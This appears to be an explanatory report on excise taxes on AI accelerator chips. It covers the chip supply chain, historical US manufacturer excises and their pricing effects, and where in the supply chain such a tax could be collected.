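# Excise taxes on AI accelerator chips collected at manufacture or import

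## What a chip excise is and how AI chips reach a data center

An AI chip excise is a one-time tax on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Accelerators include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs mainly for its own data centers. Unlike a general sales tax, an excise applies to one kind of good, such as fuel, alcohol or tobacco. The maker, designer or importer of an AI chip pays the tax when it first sells the chip, uses it or brings it into the country.

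### How it differs from a tariff, a profits tax and a tax on use

If an accelerator sells for $30,000 and the excise is 10 percent (both figures are illustrative), the designer owes $3,000 on the sale, wherever the chip was made. A tariff applies only to imports, so a buyer faces it on a chip from Taiwan but not on one from Arizona. The United States has had a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips since January 2026 (EY 2026). An excise at the same rate would also cover chips made and sold domestically.

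A company owes a profits tax only on what it has left after costs. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A chip excise would be due on every chip, whether or not anyone made a profit. AI companies that lose money would still bear the tax to the extent that sellers raised prices for hardware or rented computing.

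A tax on chips is different from a tax on what the chips do. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish compute taxes, which fall on computational resources or the ownership of hardware, from taxes on tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) and other output. Hardware is a stock, measured at a given moment, while computation is a flow, measured per hour or per year. Korinek and Lockwood classify a tax on the stock as a tax on capital, and a tax on the flow as a tax on consumption when final consumers pay it. They mostly prefer the consumption tax while humans remain the main consumers, because a tax on hardware discourages productive investment.

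A chip excise is a tax on the stock of chips, but an unusual one because it charges only once, when each chip is added to the stock. An annual hardware tax would charge the owner every year. Chips already running when the excise starts go untaxed unless lawmakers cover them some other way. The excise is also the same however much the chip is used, whereas a token tax would charge nothing for an idle chip. Spread over four years, a $3,000 excise comes to about 9 cents per hour of use if the chip runs constantly and about 17 cents if it runs half the time.

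The base of a tax is the thing the tax authority measures. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* quotes a specialist who said it is hard to work out what one token is, adding that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." A chip excise has a physical base that is easy to count, although somebody still has to decide which chips are AI accelerators.

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a tax on the producers of computing hardware from a tax on its owners. If a chip company earns rents, meaning returns above what it needed to make the investment worthwhile, taxing those rents is an efficient way to raise money. A chip excise taxes each chip rather than those rents, even when the chip company pays it, so a new entrant with thin margins would owe as much on a $30,000 chip as Nvidia would.

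### Rates and burdens

An ad valorem tax, such as the 2026 tariff, is a percentage of the price. A specific tax is a fixed sum per unit, which for accelerators could be a chip or a measure of computing power. A specific tax per chip takes a larger share of the price of lower-priced chips. A tax of $3,000 is 10 percent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator and 30 percent of the price of a $10,000 one, whereas an ad valorem tax takes the same share of both.

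Lawmakers choose which company sends the money from a chip excise to the treasury, but they cannot choose how the burden is divided among buyers, sellers and others, such as workers or suppliers. Economists call this division the tax's incidence. They usually measure the buyer's share by pass-through, the rise in the buyer's price for each dollar of tax. If a $3,000 excise raises the price of an accelerator from $30,000 to $32,400, pass-through is 80 percent, and the seller absorbs the remaining $600.

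### Three aims

The simplest reason to tax anything is to raise revenue. A tax meant for this should change behavior little, since every purchase it deters is revenue lost. Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026), a blog post, defends a possible tax on GPUs on roughly these grounds, but only for an emergency in which better taxes are already raising nearly all they can and the government still risks a debt spiral. The post concedes that the tax would have significant economic costs.

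A corrective tax, by contrast, is meant to reduce purchases that harm other people by making buyers pay for the harm. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and in theory its rate should equal the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses possible harms ranging from catastrophic risk to higher electricity bills for people who live near data centers. In one of its examples, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. A chip excise would track that harm only loosely, since the tax on a chip would be the same in a region with power to spare as in Ohio. It would also be a loose fit for concerns mainly about very large training runs, like those in the online essay *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, because the same accelerator can be used to train a frontier model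 or analyze medical scans.

These two aims conflict. As the Tax Policy Center argued in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI. A government that wants both has to decide how much of one to give up.

Lawmakers can also tax a product to pay for a particular program, often through a trust fund. Recent American bills on AI follow this pattern. The token tax described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The bill announced in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Faivre and Cen add that a tax could fund government oversight of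 AI, which needs auditors and technical staff. A program with its own tax has a protected source of money, but its budget rises and falls with sales of the taxed good.

### From designer to data center

An accelerator passes through many companies before it is used. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories to make them. Its main American rival in merchant chips, those sold to other companies, is AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design custom accelerators for their own data centers, often with help from Broadcom or Marvell. Nvidia is by far the largest seller, but sales figures somewhat overstate its lead because a cloud company that installs its own chips records no sale.

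Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes other companies' chips on silicon wafers. This is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which had a record 72.5 percent of the world foundry business in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover all chips, including those in phones and cars. TSMC's share of AI accelerators is probably higher, since Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on it. The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that AI server chips were keeping TSMC's 3-nanometer and 5/4-nanometer lines, two of its most advanced generations of manufacturing, completely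 full.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) placed right beside it so that data travels only a short distance. Three companies supply HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101, presumably because of rounding.) Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), though it based these figures on export statistics rather than the companies' accounts. The same three companies took about 87 percent of all DRAM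 revenue in the third quarter, based on figures in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

A packager then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base and connects them. The accelerator is complete only after this step. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, and other large packagers include ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reported that demand for AI chips and advanced packaging drove TSMC's record profit in the third quarter of 2026, when its operating margin was 58.7 percent. The parts may cross several borders on the way. According to the Bernstein analysis, 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, a long-established center of chip packaging.

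Accelerators next go to server assemblers. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, fit them onto boards and build the boards into servers and whole racks, while Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. Accelerators therefore often reach the United States inside larger machines, alongside general-purpose processors, networking gear and power supplies. The importer, the company responsible to customs for the shipment, could be the server maker, a distributor or the cloud company that ordered the equipment.

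The share of America's AI hardware that comes in this way is uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include companies that would pay the tariff, assumes in its study of chip tariffs that imports supply 80 percent of the computing in American data centers. The Next Web, in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, called the figure defensible, given where packaging and assembly happen, but noted that it is an estimate and does not come from customs records.

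AI chips end up in data centers owned by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, or by specialists such as CoreWeave. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies like these. In *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides a data center's capital cost into physical plant and information technology. The physical plant supplies power, cooling and structural support, while information technology includes servers, storage and networking equipment. A chip excise would fall directly on only the accelerators, which are part of the information technology, so a 10 percent tax on chips would add much less than 10 percent to the cost of a data center.

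### The idea in late 2026

Most proposals for a chip excise are short. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* mentions a one-time tax on GPUs at manufacture or sale as one of several options. The Stanford economist Charles Jones ended his 2025 lecture slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by asking whether to tax GPUs and spend the money on safety research.

Ramzanali's October 2026 list of AI taxes is the fullest, with 34 entries. Two of them, a computer equipment tax and an AI chip tariff or export fee, are listed under chips. He lists the payers as data center operators and chip importers and exporters. That leaves out a designer that sells an American-made chip to an American customer, so even this list has no separate entry for the excise in its full form.

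Members of Congress have also proposed taxing things other than chips. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported in June that Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for an excise on the energy that data centers use and Representative Greg Casar for a tax on tokens. Senator Mike Rounds gave the main Republican objection, that taxing AI in the United States would slow development or push it abroad. In August, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, proposed something somewhat closer to a tax on hardware. His draft, described in Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026), would end existing tax incentives for building data centers and put an excise on those that mainly handle AI computing. One reason for the interest in taxes is that, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress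 can pass major tax legislation by simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most regulatory bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

No country appears to have enacted a true chip excise. The American tariff comes closest, but it excludes chips made in the United States. Nvidia and AMD have also agreed to pay the US government in connection with export licenses for chips bound for China. The Tax Policy Center analyzed this charge, which applies only to exported chips, as an export tax.

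## Earlier US excises on manufactured goods

Between 1932 and 1965 the United States taxed many manufactured goods at the factory. For part of that time the taxed goods included some early electronic computers. The United States imposed the same kind of tax on medical devices in 2013.

### Emergency taxes that lasted three decades

Congress passed the Revenue Act of 1932 to raise money in the Depression. For most of the durable goods it covered, the manufacturer or importer owed a percentage of its own selling price. The Senate Finance Committee struck out the House's taxes on refrigerators, cameras, sporting goods, candy and soft drinks, among others, in its report on the bill, *Revenue Act of 1932* (1932). It expected the remaining excises, together with some import duties, to raise $277.5 million in the fiscal year. The final law taxed most of the goods the committee had removed.

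The rates were low at first. At the start of 1940, manufacturers owed 3 percent on cars, 2 percent on trucks and vehicle parts, and 5 percent on radios, according to the Senate Finance Committee staff's *Descriptive Summary and Issues of Federal Excise Taxation* (1948). Receipts from all federal excises nearly tripled from $633 million in 1932 to $1.76 billion in 1934, according to the FRED data series *Federal government current tax receipts* (2026). Much of that came from other excises, including those on alcohol, which became legal again in 1933.

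Congress had meant many of these taxes to be temporary. Between 1934 and 1938 it dropped those on candy, soft drinks, furs, jewelry, cameras and sporting goods, according to a 1956 account by the Tax Foundation, a research group. It kept the taxes on cars and radios, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Extend Certain Excise Taxes and Postage Rates* recommended extending the remaining temporary provisions.

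The U.S. Congress' *Revenue Act of 1941* (1941), passed that September during World War II, changed the taxes on cars, radios and refrigerators and added new ones collected from manufacturers. Congress wanted to raise revenue, hold down inflation and steer materials toward defense. By 1945 the rate was 7 percent on cars, 10 percent on radios, 20 percent on light bulbs and 25 percent on cameras. Even at these rates, the taxes on durable goods raised modest revenue. In fiscal 1947, all excises brought in $7.3 billion, including $542 million from vehicles, parts and tires and $37 million from refrigerators and air conditioners. Alcohol and tobacco supplied about half of the total.

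Some of the wartime rates were due to lapse six months after the fighting ended, but in 1947 Congress extended them with no end date. The House passed large cuts in 1950, just before the Korean War broke out. By 1963 the tax on cars was 10 percent and due to fall to 7, and the Senate Finance Committee (1963) wanted to delay that cut and others by another year to avoid losing $1.7 billion in revenue. The Senate Finance Committee (1964) backed extending the rates for one more year, which would preserve $1.8 billion.

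In June 1965, the Senate passed its bill to cut excise taxes by 84 votes to 3, according to Voteview's *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 116*, and the U.S. Congress' *Excise Tax Reduction Act of 1965* (1965) became law six days later. The act cut the car tax to 7 percent and repealed many of the other taxes. The committee expected that, once fully in effect, its version of the bill would reduce excise collections for the general budget from $11.4 billion a year to about $6.8 billion.

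The Senate Finance Committee's *Excise Tax Reduction Act of 1965* (1965) explains the committee's reasons for cutting excise taxes. Congress had imposed most of them in emergencies and never planned them as a system, so they penalized the buyers and makers of whichever goods happened to be taxed. Taxes on refrigerators and televisions also took a larger share of income from poorer families. Others fell on business equipment and might discourage companies from using "the most advanced and efficient machines." Compliance was also a burden, especially for the tax on car parts, which nearly 8,000 manufacturers and importers had to pay.

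Some of these complaints would not apply to AI chips, since few poor families buy data center accelerators and a small number of companies design most of them. The objection to taxing business equipment would still apply in full, because nearly every accelerator is business equipment.

The committee was willing to keep three kinds of excise: charges on people who benefit from a government service, such as the gasoline tax that pays for highways; taxes meant to regulate, such as those on gambling; and taxes on alcohol and tobacco. A chip excise that only raised general revenue would fit none of these categories. One that paid for power lines or government oversight of AI would fit better.

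### How the business machines tax reached computers

The 1941 act put a 10 percent tax on business machines. The law named each type of machine it taxed, and by 1965 it listed about 44, including typewriters, pencil sharpeners, punch card machines and "computing machines." No company was selling an electronic computer when Congress wrote that term, so the tax authorities later had to decide whether it covered electronic computers.

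The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) changed its position twice on whether early computers were taxable, as the U.S. Court of Claims' *International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965) describes. In the early 1950s IBM and Remington Rand were the main competitors in larger electronic computing systems, and both paid the tax. IBM's Type 604 and Remington's Univac 60 and 120 worked with punched cards, and operators programmed them by plugging wires into a board. In April 1955 Remington asked the IRS to rule that its Univacs were not taxable, and the IRS agreed two days later in a short telegram.

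IBM heard of the telegram from its customers. In July it urgently requested the same ruling on its 604, which was identical to Remington's computer in all significant respects. The IRS answered more than two years later, in November 1957, telling IBM that electronic computing equipment was taxable after all, for the past as well as the future. A week later it told Remington that its machines would also be taxable, but only from February 1958. The IRS had also refunded about $87,000 of Remington's earlier payments. Remington therefore sold these computers free of the tax for six years while IBM paid it.

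IBM sued for $13.3 million. By then it accepted that the 604 was a business machine and argued only that the IRS could not tax one competitor but not the other on identical products. The court agreed in 1965 and ordered a refund. The chief judge dissented. He called the case a deplorable example of unequal treatment, but noted that IBM had not shown that it lost a single sale and that nobody disputed the tax was legally due. The Tax Adviser (2012) reported that the IRS would not follow the decision.

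The business machines tax reached some electronic computers, but the Senate Finance Committee noted in 1965 that "many of the larger automatic data processing machines" had escaped it, which made an already uneven tax more erratic. In total, the tax then raised $75 million a year, up from $25 million in 1947.

The case matters for AI chips because the accelerator market also has few sellers. If the tax office ruled that an Nvidia chip was taxable and a competing AMD chip was not, AMD could gain a price advantage as large as the tax, and a slow correction would do as much damage as the original mistake.

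### Stages of trade, parts and definitions

A tax on the manufacturer's price is higher for companies that do more of their own distribution. Suppose one company sells a radio to wholesalers for $50, while a competitor runs its own warehouses and sells an identical radio directly to shops for $60. At a 10 percent rate, the first company owes $5 and the second owes $6, although shoppers may pay the same price for both radios. The Tax Foundation estimated that a 10 percent tax on the manufacturer's price came to between 5 and 7 percent of the retail price.

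Congress could avoid this problem by taxing the retail sale, as it did for jewelry, furs, cosmetics and luggage, but then it had to collect from far more businesses. The jewelry tax alone involved between 100,000 and 200,000 shops and raised $220 million a year. In 1964 the Senate Finance Committee planned to collect the four retail taxes from manufacturers instead, but they were still collected from retailers when Congress repealed them.

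Taxing both radio tubes and finished radios would tax the tubes twice, because the price of a radio includes the cost of its tubes. Congress therefore let manufacturers buy parts tax-free if they were going to build them into another taxed product. But the law taxed any tube "suitable for use" in a radio, whether or not it was designed for one, so a company that built such a tube into untaxed equipment still bore the tax.

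The Senate Finance Committee's *Removing the Manufacturers' Excise Tax from the Sales of Certain Component Parts* (1955) explains that the tax rules then differed by type of part. A maker of refrigeration equipment could buy components tax-free whether or not the finished equipment was taxable. Under a 1932 IRS ruling, manufacturers could also sell most car parts to each other tax-free, but a buyer who had already paid the tax on a part could not get it back if the part went into an untaxed product. Radio components and camera lenses had no such relief. The committee proposed a single rule for all these parts, which would exempt any part that a manufacturer built into another product, refund any tax already paid on it, and tax only parts sold for repair or replacement. It expected this and a related change to cost just $1 million a year.

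Repealing the tax on a finished product could end a tax exemption for its components. Makers of refrigerators and ovens had been buying light bulbs free of tax because the finished appliances were taxable. The 1965 bill ended the tax on appliances at once but kept the one on bulbs for another six months. The committee added a provision so that appliance makers would not have to pay the bulb tax during that period. It also kept the tax on truck parts, since otherwise a company might avoid the tax on trucks by selling the parts separately.

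The same difficulty arises with AI accelerators, which contain costly parts, such as memory, and are themselves parts of servers.

Defining the taxed product led to the most hairsplitting. The IRS decided that photocopiers and fax equipment were not "duplicating machines" and that a pocket-size adding device was not an "adding machine." Equipment for sorting bank checks was a harder case. In *Rev. Rul. 62-193* (1962), the IRS held that the sorter was taxable but its central control unit was not. The control unit, the part most like a computer, stored the routing numbers of up to 4,000 destinations in electronic memory and directed the sorters where to put each check. It did no sorting itself and was not on the list of taxed products. If the sorter's manufacturer sold the two together, however, the control unit became an accessory and its price was taxable too, so a bank could avoid some tax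 by buying them separately.

Congress also drew some odd distinctions, which the Tax Foundation listed in 1956. Congress taxed dishwashers but not washing machines, phonographs but not tape recorders, and electric irons but not electric shavers. The foundation advised taxing goods that are easy to define and do not compete directly with untaxed ones. AI chips may well fail both tests, because accelerators differ from ordinary graphics chips mainly in degree.

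The list had so little principle behind it that it left plenty of room for lobbying. The Tax Foundation thought that vague criteria invited pressure from special interests and made it hard for Congress to refuse relief to any struggling industry. It observed that a system of selective excises tends to shrink except in emergencies. Exemptions also accumulated within each tax. The business machines tax exempted cash registers used for over-the-counter sales, according to OpenJurist's *4191, 4192. Repealed*, and the 1965 bill exempted school buses, camper bodies and trucks that spread fertilizer.

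One industry, the companies that cleaned and resold used motor oil, wanted to keep the 6-cent-a-gallon tax on new oil. They did not pay the tax, and their profit was usually smaller than it. Repeal would have put many of them out of business, so the Senate committee kept the tax. A chip excise would give companies selling untaxed products a similar interest in keeping it.

### What happened to prices

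When Congress cut these taxes, economists could check whether sellers passed the savings on to buyers. *Retail Price Reactions to Changes in State and Local Sales Taxes*, by the economist Poterba, reports John Due's finding that retail prices of electrical appliances fell by more than the tax did after the cuts of 1954. This can happen when wholesalers and shops set prices by adding a percentage to their costs, so that the tax is marked up at each stage, an effect economists call pyramiding. If a wholesaler adds 20 percent and a shop adds 30, a $10 tax at the factory raises the shop price by $15.60, and removing the tax lowers it by the same amount.

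Two 1967 studies examined the larger cuts of 1965, one by Brownlee and Perry and the other, *Effects of the 1965 federal excise tax reduction upon the prices of automotive replacement parts*, by Woodard and Siegelman. According to Poterba's summary, together they found that most manufacturers lowered their prices by the full amount of the tax cut, though some kept part of it.

This suggests that buyers were paying most or all of the tax, but conditions in 1965 favored passing the cut on to buyers. Carmakers had promised Congress in writing that they would pass the whole cut on to dealers and lower their suggested retail prices by the same amount. Congress was watching, and it wanted lower prices to support the economy. The Senate Finance Committee proposed that companies leasing out taxed goods be exempt from tax on later lease payments only if their customers got the benefit. A company facing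 a new tax makes no such promises, and it may raise prices more slowly than these companies lowered them.

The IBM case offers evidence closer to computing. Under the law, a manufacturer could recover a tax it had passed on only by repaying its customers or getting their written consent, so IBM had to establish who had paid. The tax it had absorbed, about $252,000, was all on computers it used itself. It had passed on the entire tax, more than $11 million, on machines it sold or leased. IBM collected 3,190 consents, but the federal government, a large customer, refused to sign any.

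IBM, a dominant computer company, added the tax to its bills, but this doesn't prove that it passed on the full burden. Without the tax, IBM might have charged a higher price and kept the difference, in which case it bore some of the burden itself.

### The medical device tax

In 2013 the federal government began taxing medical devices at 2.3 percent of the price, again collecting from the manufacturer, producer or importer. Congress put the tax in section 4191 of the tax code, the number used for the business machines tax until 1965.

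The question of who counts as the manufacturer came up again in the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201601008* (2015), which concerns a company that resold another firm's system and installed the software that ran on it. The reseller wanted the IRS to confirm that setting up the system was not "further manufacture." If it was, the reseller could count as a manufacturer and might owe the tax itself. Server makers that mount accelerators on boards and load software before delivery would have reason to ask the same question about a chip excise.

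Congress suspended the device tax after 2015 and repealed it in 2019. The rate was less than a quarter of the old tax on business machines, but the government collected it for only three years, compared with 24 for the business machines tax. World War II and then the Korean War helped keep the older tax in place, while the device tax had no comparable emergency to sustain it.

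## Where in the supply chain to collect the tax

A chip excise law has to name its collection point, which is the company and transaction at which the government assesses and collects the tax. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who legally owes a tax, from the remitter, who files the return and sends the payment. In a chip excise, one company would normally be both.

In simple economic models, the collection point does not affect who bears the tax, but in practice it can if some companies can evade the tax more easily than others. In *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016) compared American states that collected diesel tax from gas stations with states that collected it further up the supply chain, from distributors or large suppliers. Collecting upstream raised more revenue, and more of the tax was passed on to pump prices. In *Point of Collection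 and the Pass-Through of Excise Taxes*, Nesvisky (2013) gives evasion as the likely explanation. There were so many gas stations that monitoring them was costly, and because tax rates varied with the use of the diesel, sellers could evade tax by misreporting what it was for.

AI hardware looks well suited to a tax collected from a few large companies, since *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the main parts of the industry as oligopolies.

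### Six possible collection points

The table follows an accelerator from the factory to the data center. The numbers of companies are rough estimates.

| Collection point | Companies that would pay | Record of the taxable amount | Government with jurisdiction | Likely way to avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | About five | Invoice for processed wafers | Mostly Taiwan | Use a foundry in an untaxed country |
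| Designer | Ten to twenty | Invoice for finished chips | United States, for most designers | Sell through a foreign subsidiary |
| Packager | About ten | Invoice for packaging work | Mostly Taiwan, with some in Malaysia and South Korea | Move packaging to an untaxed country |
| Server assembler | Dozens | Invoice for the whole server | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and others | Shift the price onto untaxed parts |
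| Importer | Dozens of large ones and many small ones | Customs entry | United States | Misdescribe or undervalue the shipment |
| Data center | Hundreds or more | Purchase and asset records | Wherever the building stands | Rent computing from abroad |

A tax collected at the foundry would have the fewest payers, but a foundry's invoice covers only the processed silicon. The price of a finished accelerator also includes memory, packaging, design work and the designer's profit, so a 10 percent tax at the foundry would raise far less than the same tax on the finished chip. The foundry would also owe tax on some chips that later failed testing.

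For merchant chips, the designer's invoice is the best record of the market price, but custom accelerators may have no such invoice. An American designer may also sell its chips to a Taiwanese server maker and deliver them in Asia, so the sale takes place outside the United States. Congress could define the designer as the manufacturer and tax its sales anywhere in the world. Existing excise rules already treat a company as the manufacturer when it supplies the materials and keeps ownership of the goods while a contractor does the work. But a chip designer usually buys wafers that the foundry has made from its own silicon, so Congress would probably need a new definition. Foreign designers would still escape the tax, and American ones would have a reason to move their sales offices abroad.

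The packager completes the accelerator and can count the finished units exactly, which would suit a fixed tax per chip. Collecting a percentage of the price from packagers would work poorly because they generally charge for their work and never own the chips.

Server assemblers sell accelerators and the rest of the machine at a single price. If the tax applied only to the accelerators, assemblers would have reason to assign as much of that price as they could to the other parts.

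Importers already report the type and value of their shipments to US customs. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, puts US imports of processing units in the first half of 2026 at $143.2 billion, most of which escaped the 25 percent tariff because of an exemption for data centers. Customs also collects excises on imported alcohol and tobacco.

A tax on data centers could reach any chip installed in the country, whatever route it took, but deciding who should pay is hard. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the full version of Senator Wyden's August plan, would tax a data center's gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. It would charge the operator, meaning the company that runs the facility and can sell its services, even if another company owns the building. But a cloud company that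 uses a data center for its own AI products has no receipts from it, so the staff would estimate minimum receipts from the center's costs plus a profit margin. These estimates might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to any center where a single customer uses more than half the capacity and spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services overall.

A one-time tax on newly installed chips would not need an estimate of receipts, because the buyer's accounts would normally show what it paid. It would still need the definitions of a data center and an operator, and exclusions for small ones. The staff did not decide how to treat foreign data centers, though they decided to tax services sold to Americans from data centers in space.

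### Reaching chips made abroad

Fewer companies have to pay an excise when the taxed industry is concentrated. The Government Accountability Office's *Excise Taxes* (2024) examined the excise on fishing and archery equipment. About 2,500 taxpayers pay it each year, but the largest tenth of them paid 94 percent of the total in fiscal 2023. Revenue from a chip excise would probably be at least as concentrated.

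Concentration in the supply chain may not make an American tax cheap to collect, because the most concentrated stage is fabrication, and TSMC does most of that in Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the supply chain is narrow enough for governments to monitor chip fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly. That may well be right, but the proposal assumes that those governments would cooperate. Taiwan could tax TSMC's sales, but it has little reason to burden its leading export industry for the benefit of the US treasury.

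US excise law taxes the importer when a product is made abroad. The IRS's *Superfund Chemical Taxes* (2023), proposed rules for taxes on hazardous chemicals, explains that a foreign manufacturer owes nothing when it sells to an American importer, because the chemical has not yet entered the country. The tax applies when the importer first sells or uses the chemical. The IRS cited a 1931 Supreme Court case on motorcycles for the same principle.

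It can be hard to say who the importer is. According to GAO, a customs broker who handles the paperwork does not owe the excise, because the goods belong to someone else. IRS lawyers concluded in 2011 that the importer is generally the first American buyer whose order causes the goods to enter the country. But in 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled that the importers were the foreign tire makers who had arranged the shipping, not the American wholesaler who ordered the tires. The government filed a notice of appeal. A cloud company and a Taiwanese assembler could have the same dispute over servers, with billions of dollars at stake. The Superfund law avoids much of the difficulty by defining the importer as whoever enters the goods at customs, and a chip excise could use the same definition.

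Small importers are a likely source of unpaid tax. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1987) examined the tax on cars with poor fuel economy, using a sample of independent imports through four customs districts in 1983 and 1984. Less than 1 percent of the independent importers had paid, whereas most importers authorized by the carmakers had. Under a chip tax, Nvidia's regular customers might similarly pay while resellers of a few dozen chips do not. These resellers probably handle a small share of the market, so the lost revenue would be modest, but competitors that paid the tax would be at a disadvantage. Customs could prevent much of this by collecting the tax before releasing the goods instead of waiting for a quarterly return.

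An import-based tax also misses chips that never enter the United States. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reported that the US government requires Taiwanese-made chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, which lets it charge the import tariff.

### One chip from Taiwan to Texas

Suppose the United States has a 10 percent excise tax on AI chips. TSMC fabricates and packages an accelerator in Taiwan for an American designer. The designer sells it for $30,000 to a server maker, which installs it in a server at a plant in Mexico. The server maker's American subsidiary imports the server into Texas and sells it for $50,000 to a cloud company.

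The United States cannot tax TSMC's sale to the designer. It could tax the designer's sale to the Mexican plant only if Congress extended the tax to sales abroad, and the designer might not know when it made the sale whether the server was going to Texas or Germany. Customs could collect the tax when the server crosses the border, as it does with a tariff. Under the usual excise rule, the tax would come due slightly later, when the subsidiary sells the server to the cloud company. If the cloud company imported the server itself, it would owe the tax when it started using the server.

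The tax should be $3,000 at any of these points if the law taxes only the chip. A 10 percent tax on the whole server would be $5,000, including $2,000 on parts that are not accelerators. The designer's invoice to the Mexican plant is good evidence of the chip's price because the two companies are independent. For goods without a usable sale price, federal customs rules in the eCFR list substitutes in order: the price of identical goods, the price of similar goods, then a figure worked back from the American resale price or built up from production costs. Customs would have to apply these methods to the chip inside the server as well as to the server.

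If Congress taxed both the designer's sale and the importer's, the same chip would owe $6,000. It could prevent this in several ways:

- **Credit for tax already paid.** The designer pays $3,000, and the importer uses proof of that payment to cancel its own bill. The Superfund taxes follow a similar principle, since Congress wanted to charge any given quantity of a chemical only once.
- **Tax-free sales between registered companies.** The designer charges no tax to a registered server maker, which owes the $3,000 once the server reaches an American buyer. If the server goes to Germany, nobody owes the tax. The IRS would have trouble auditing a plant in Mexico, so it would probably want to register the American subsidiary and require a financial guarantee.
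- **Refunds for exports.** The designer pays on every chip and somebody claims the money back on those that leave the country. Under the Superfund law, companies can sell chemicals tax-free for export if they can prove that the goods left, or claim a credit or refund afterwards.

Taxing only the first sale or use inside the United States would be simpler. The importer would pay the tax on chips that arrive finished, and the designer would pay it on chips completed in the country. Credits would be needed only in unusual cases, and the designer would not have to trace each chip it sold in Asia.

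### What the chemical taxes offer

The United States has twice taxed an ingredient inside an imported product. In 1990 it began taxing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including a solvent that electronics factories used to clean circuit boards. Under federal regulations (*26 CFR Part 52*), the tax on each chemical was its weight times a base rate times a measure of the damage it does. Congress also taxed imported goods made with these chemicals, even if none of the chemical was left in the product, because foreign factories could otherwise have used the solvents untaxed and undercut American ones.

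The section on *Imported taxable products* in the Code of Federal Regulations gives importers three ways to calculate the tax. The most accurate is to use the actual weight of the chemicals, which a signed letter from the manufacturer may be enough to establish. Otherwise, the importer uses a government table of standard weights, based on the most common way of making each product. If the table has no figure, the tax is 1 percent of the product's value. In the regulations' example, the total tax on 100 video recorders imported in 1991, at a standard 0.0586 pounds of solvent each, was $6.42.

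The table, which covered integrated circuits, circuit cards and computers, shows how such a shortcut can go wrong. The standard weight for a computer's processing unit was about half a pound if it was worth up to $100,000, but nearly 28 pounds if it was worth more. At 1991 rates, the tax jumped from about 55 cents to $30 at that threshold. That was too little to justify redesigning a computer, but a similar jump in a chip excise could be worth thousands of dollars, giving companies good reason to divide their servers into cheaper units.

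A table for AI servers would also need frequent updates. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose about three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24 percent from a year earlier and the value more than doubled. A tax per server would have missed nearly all of this growth in value.

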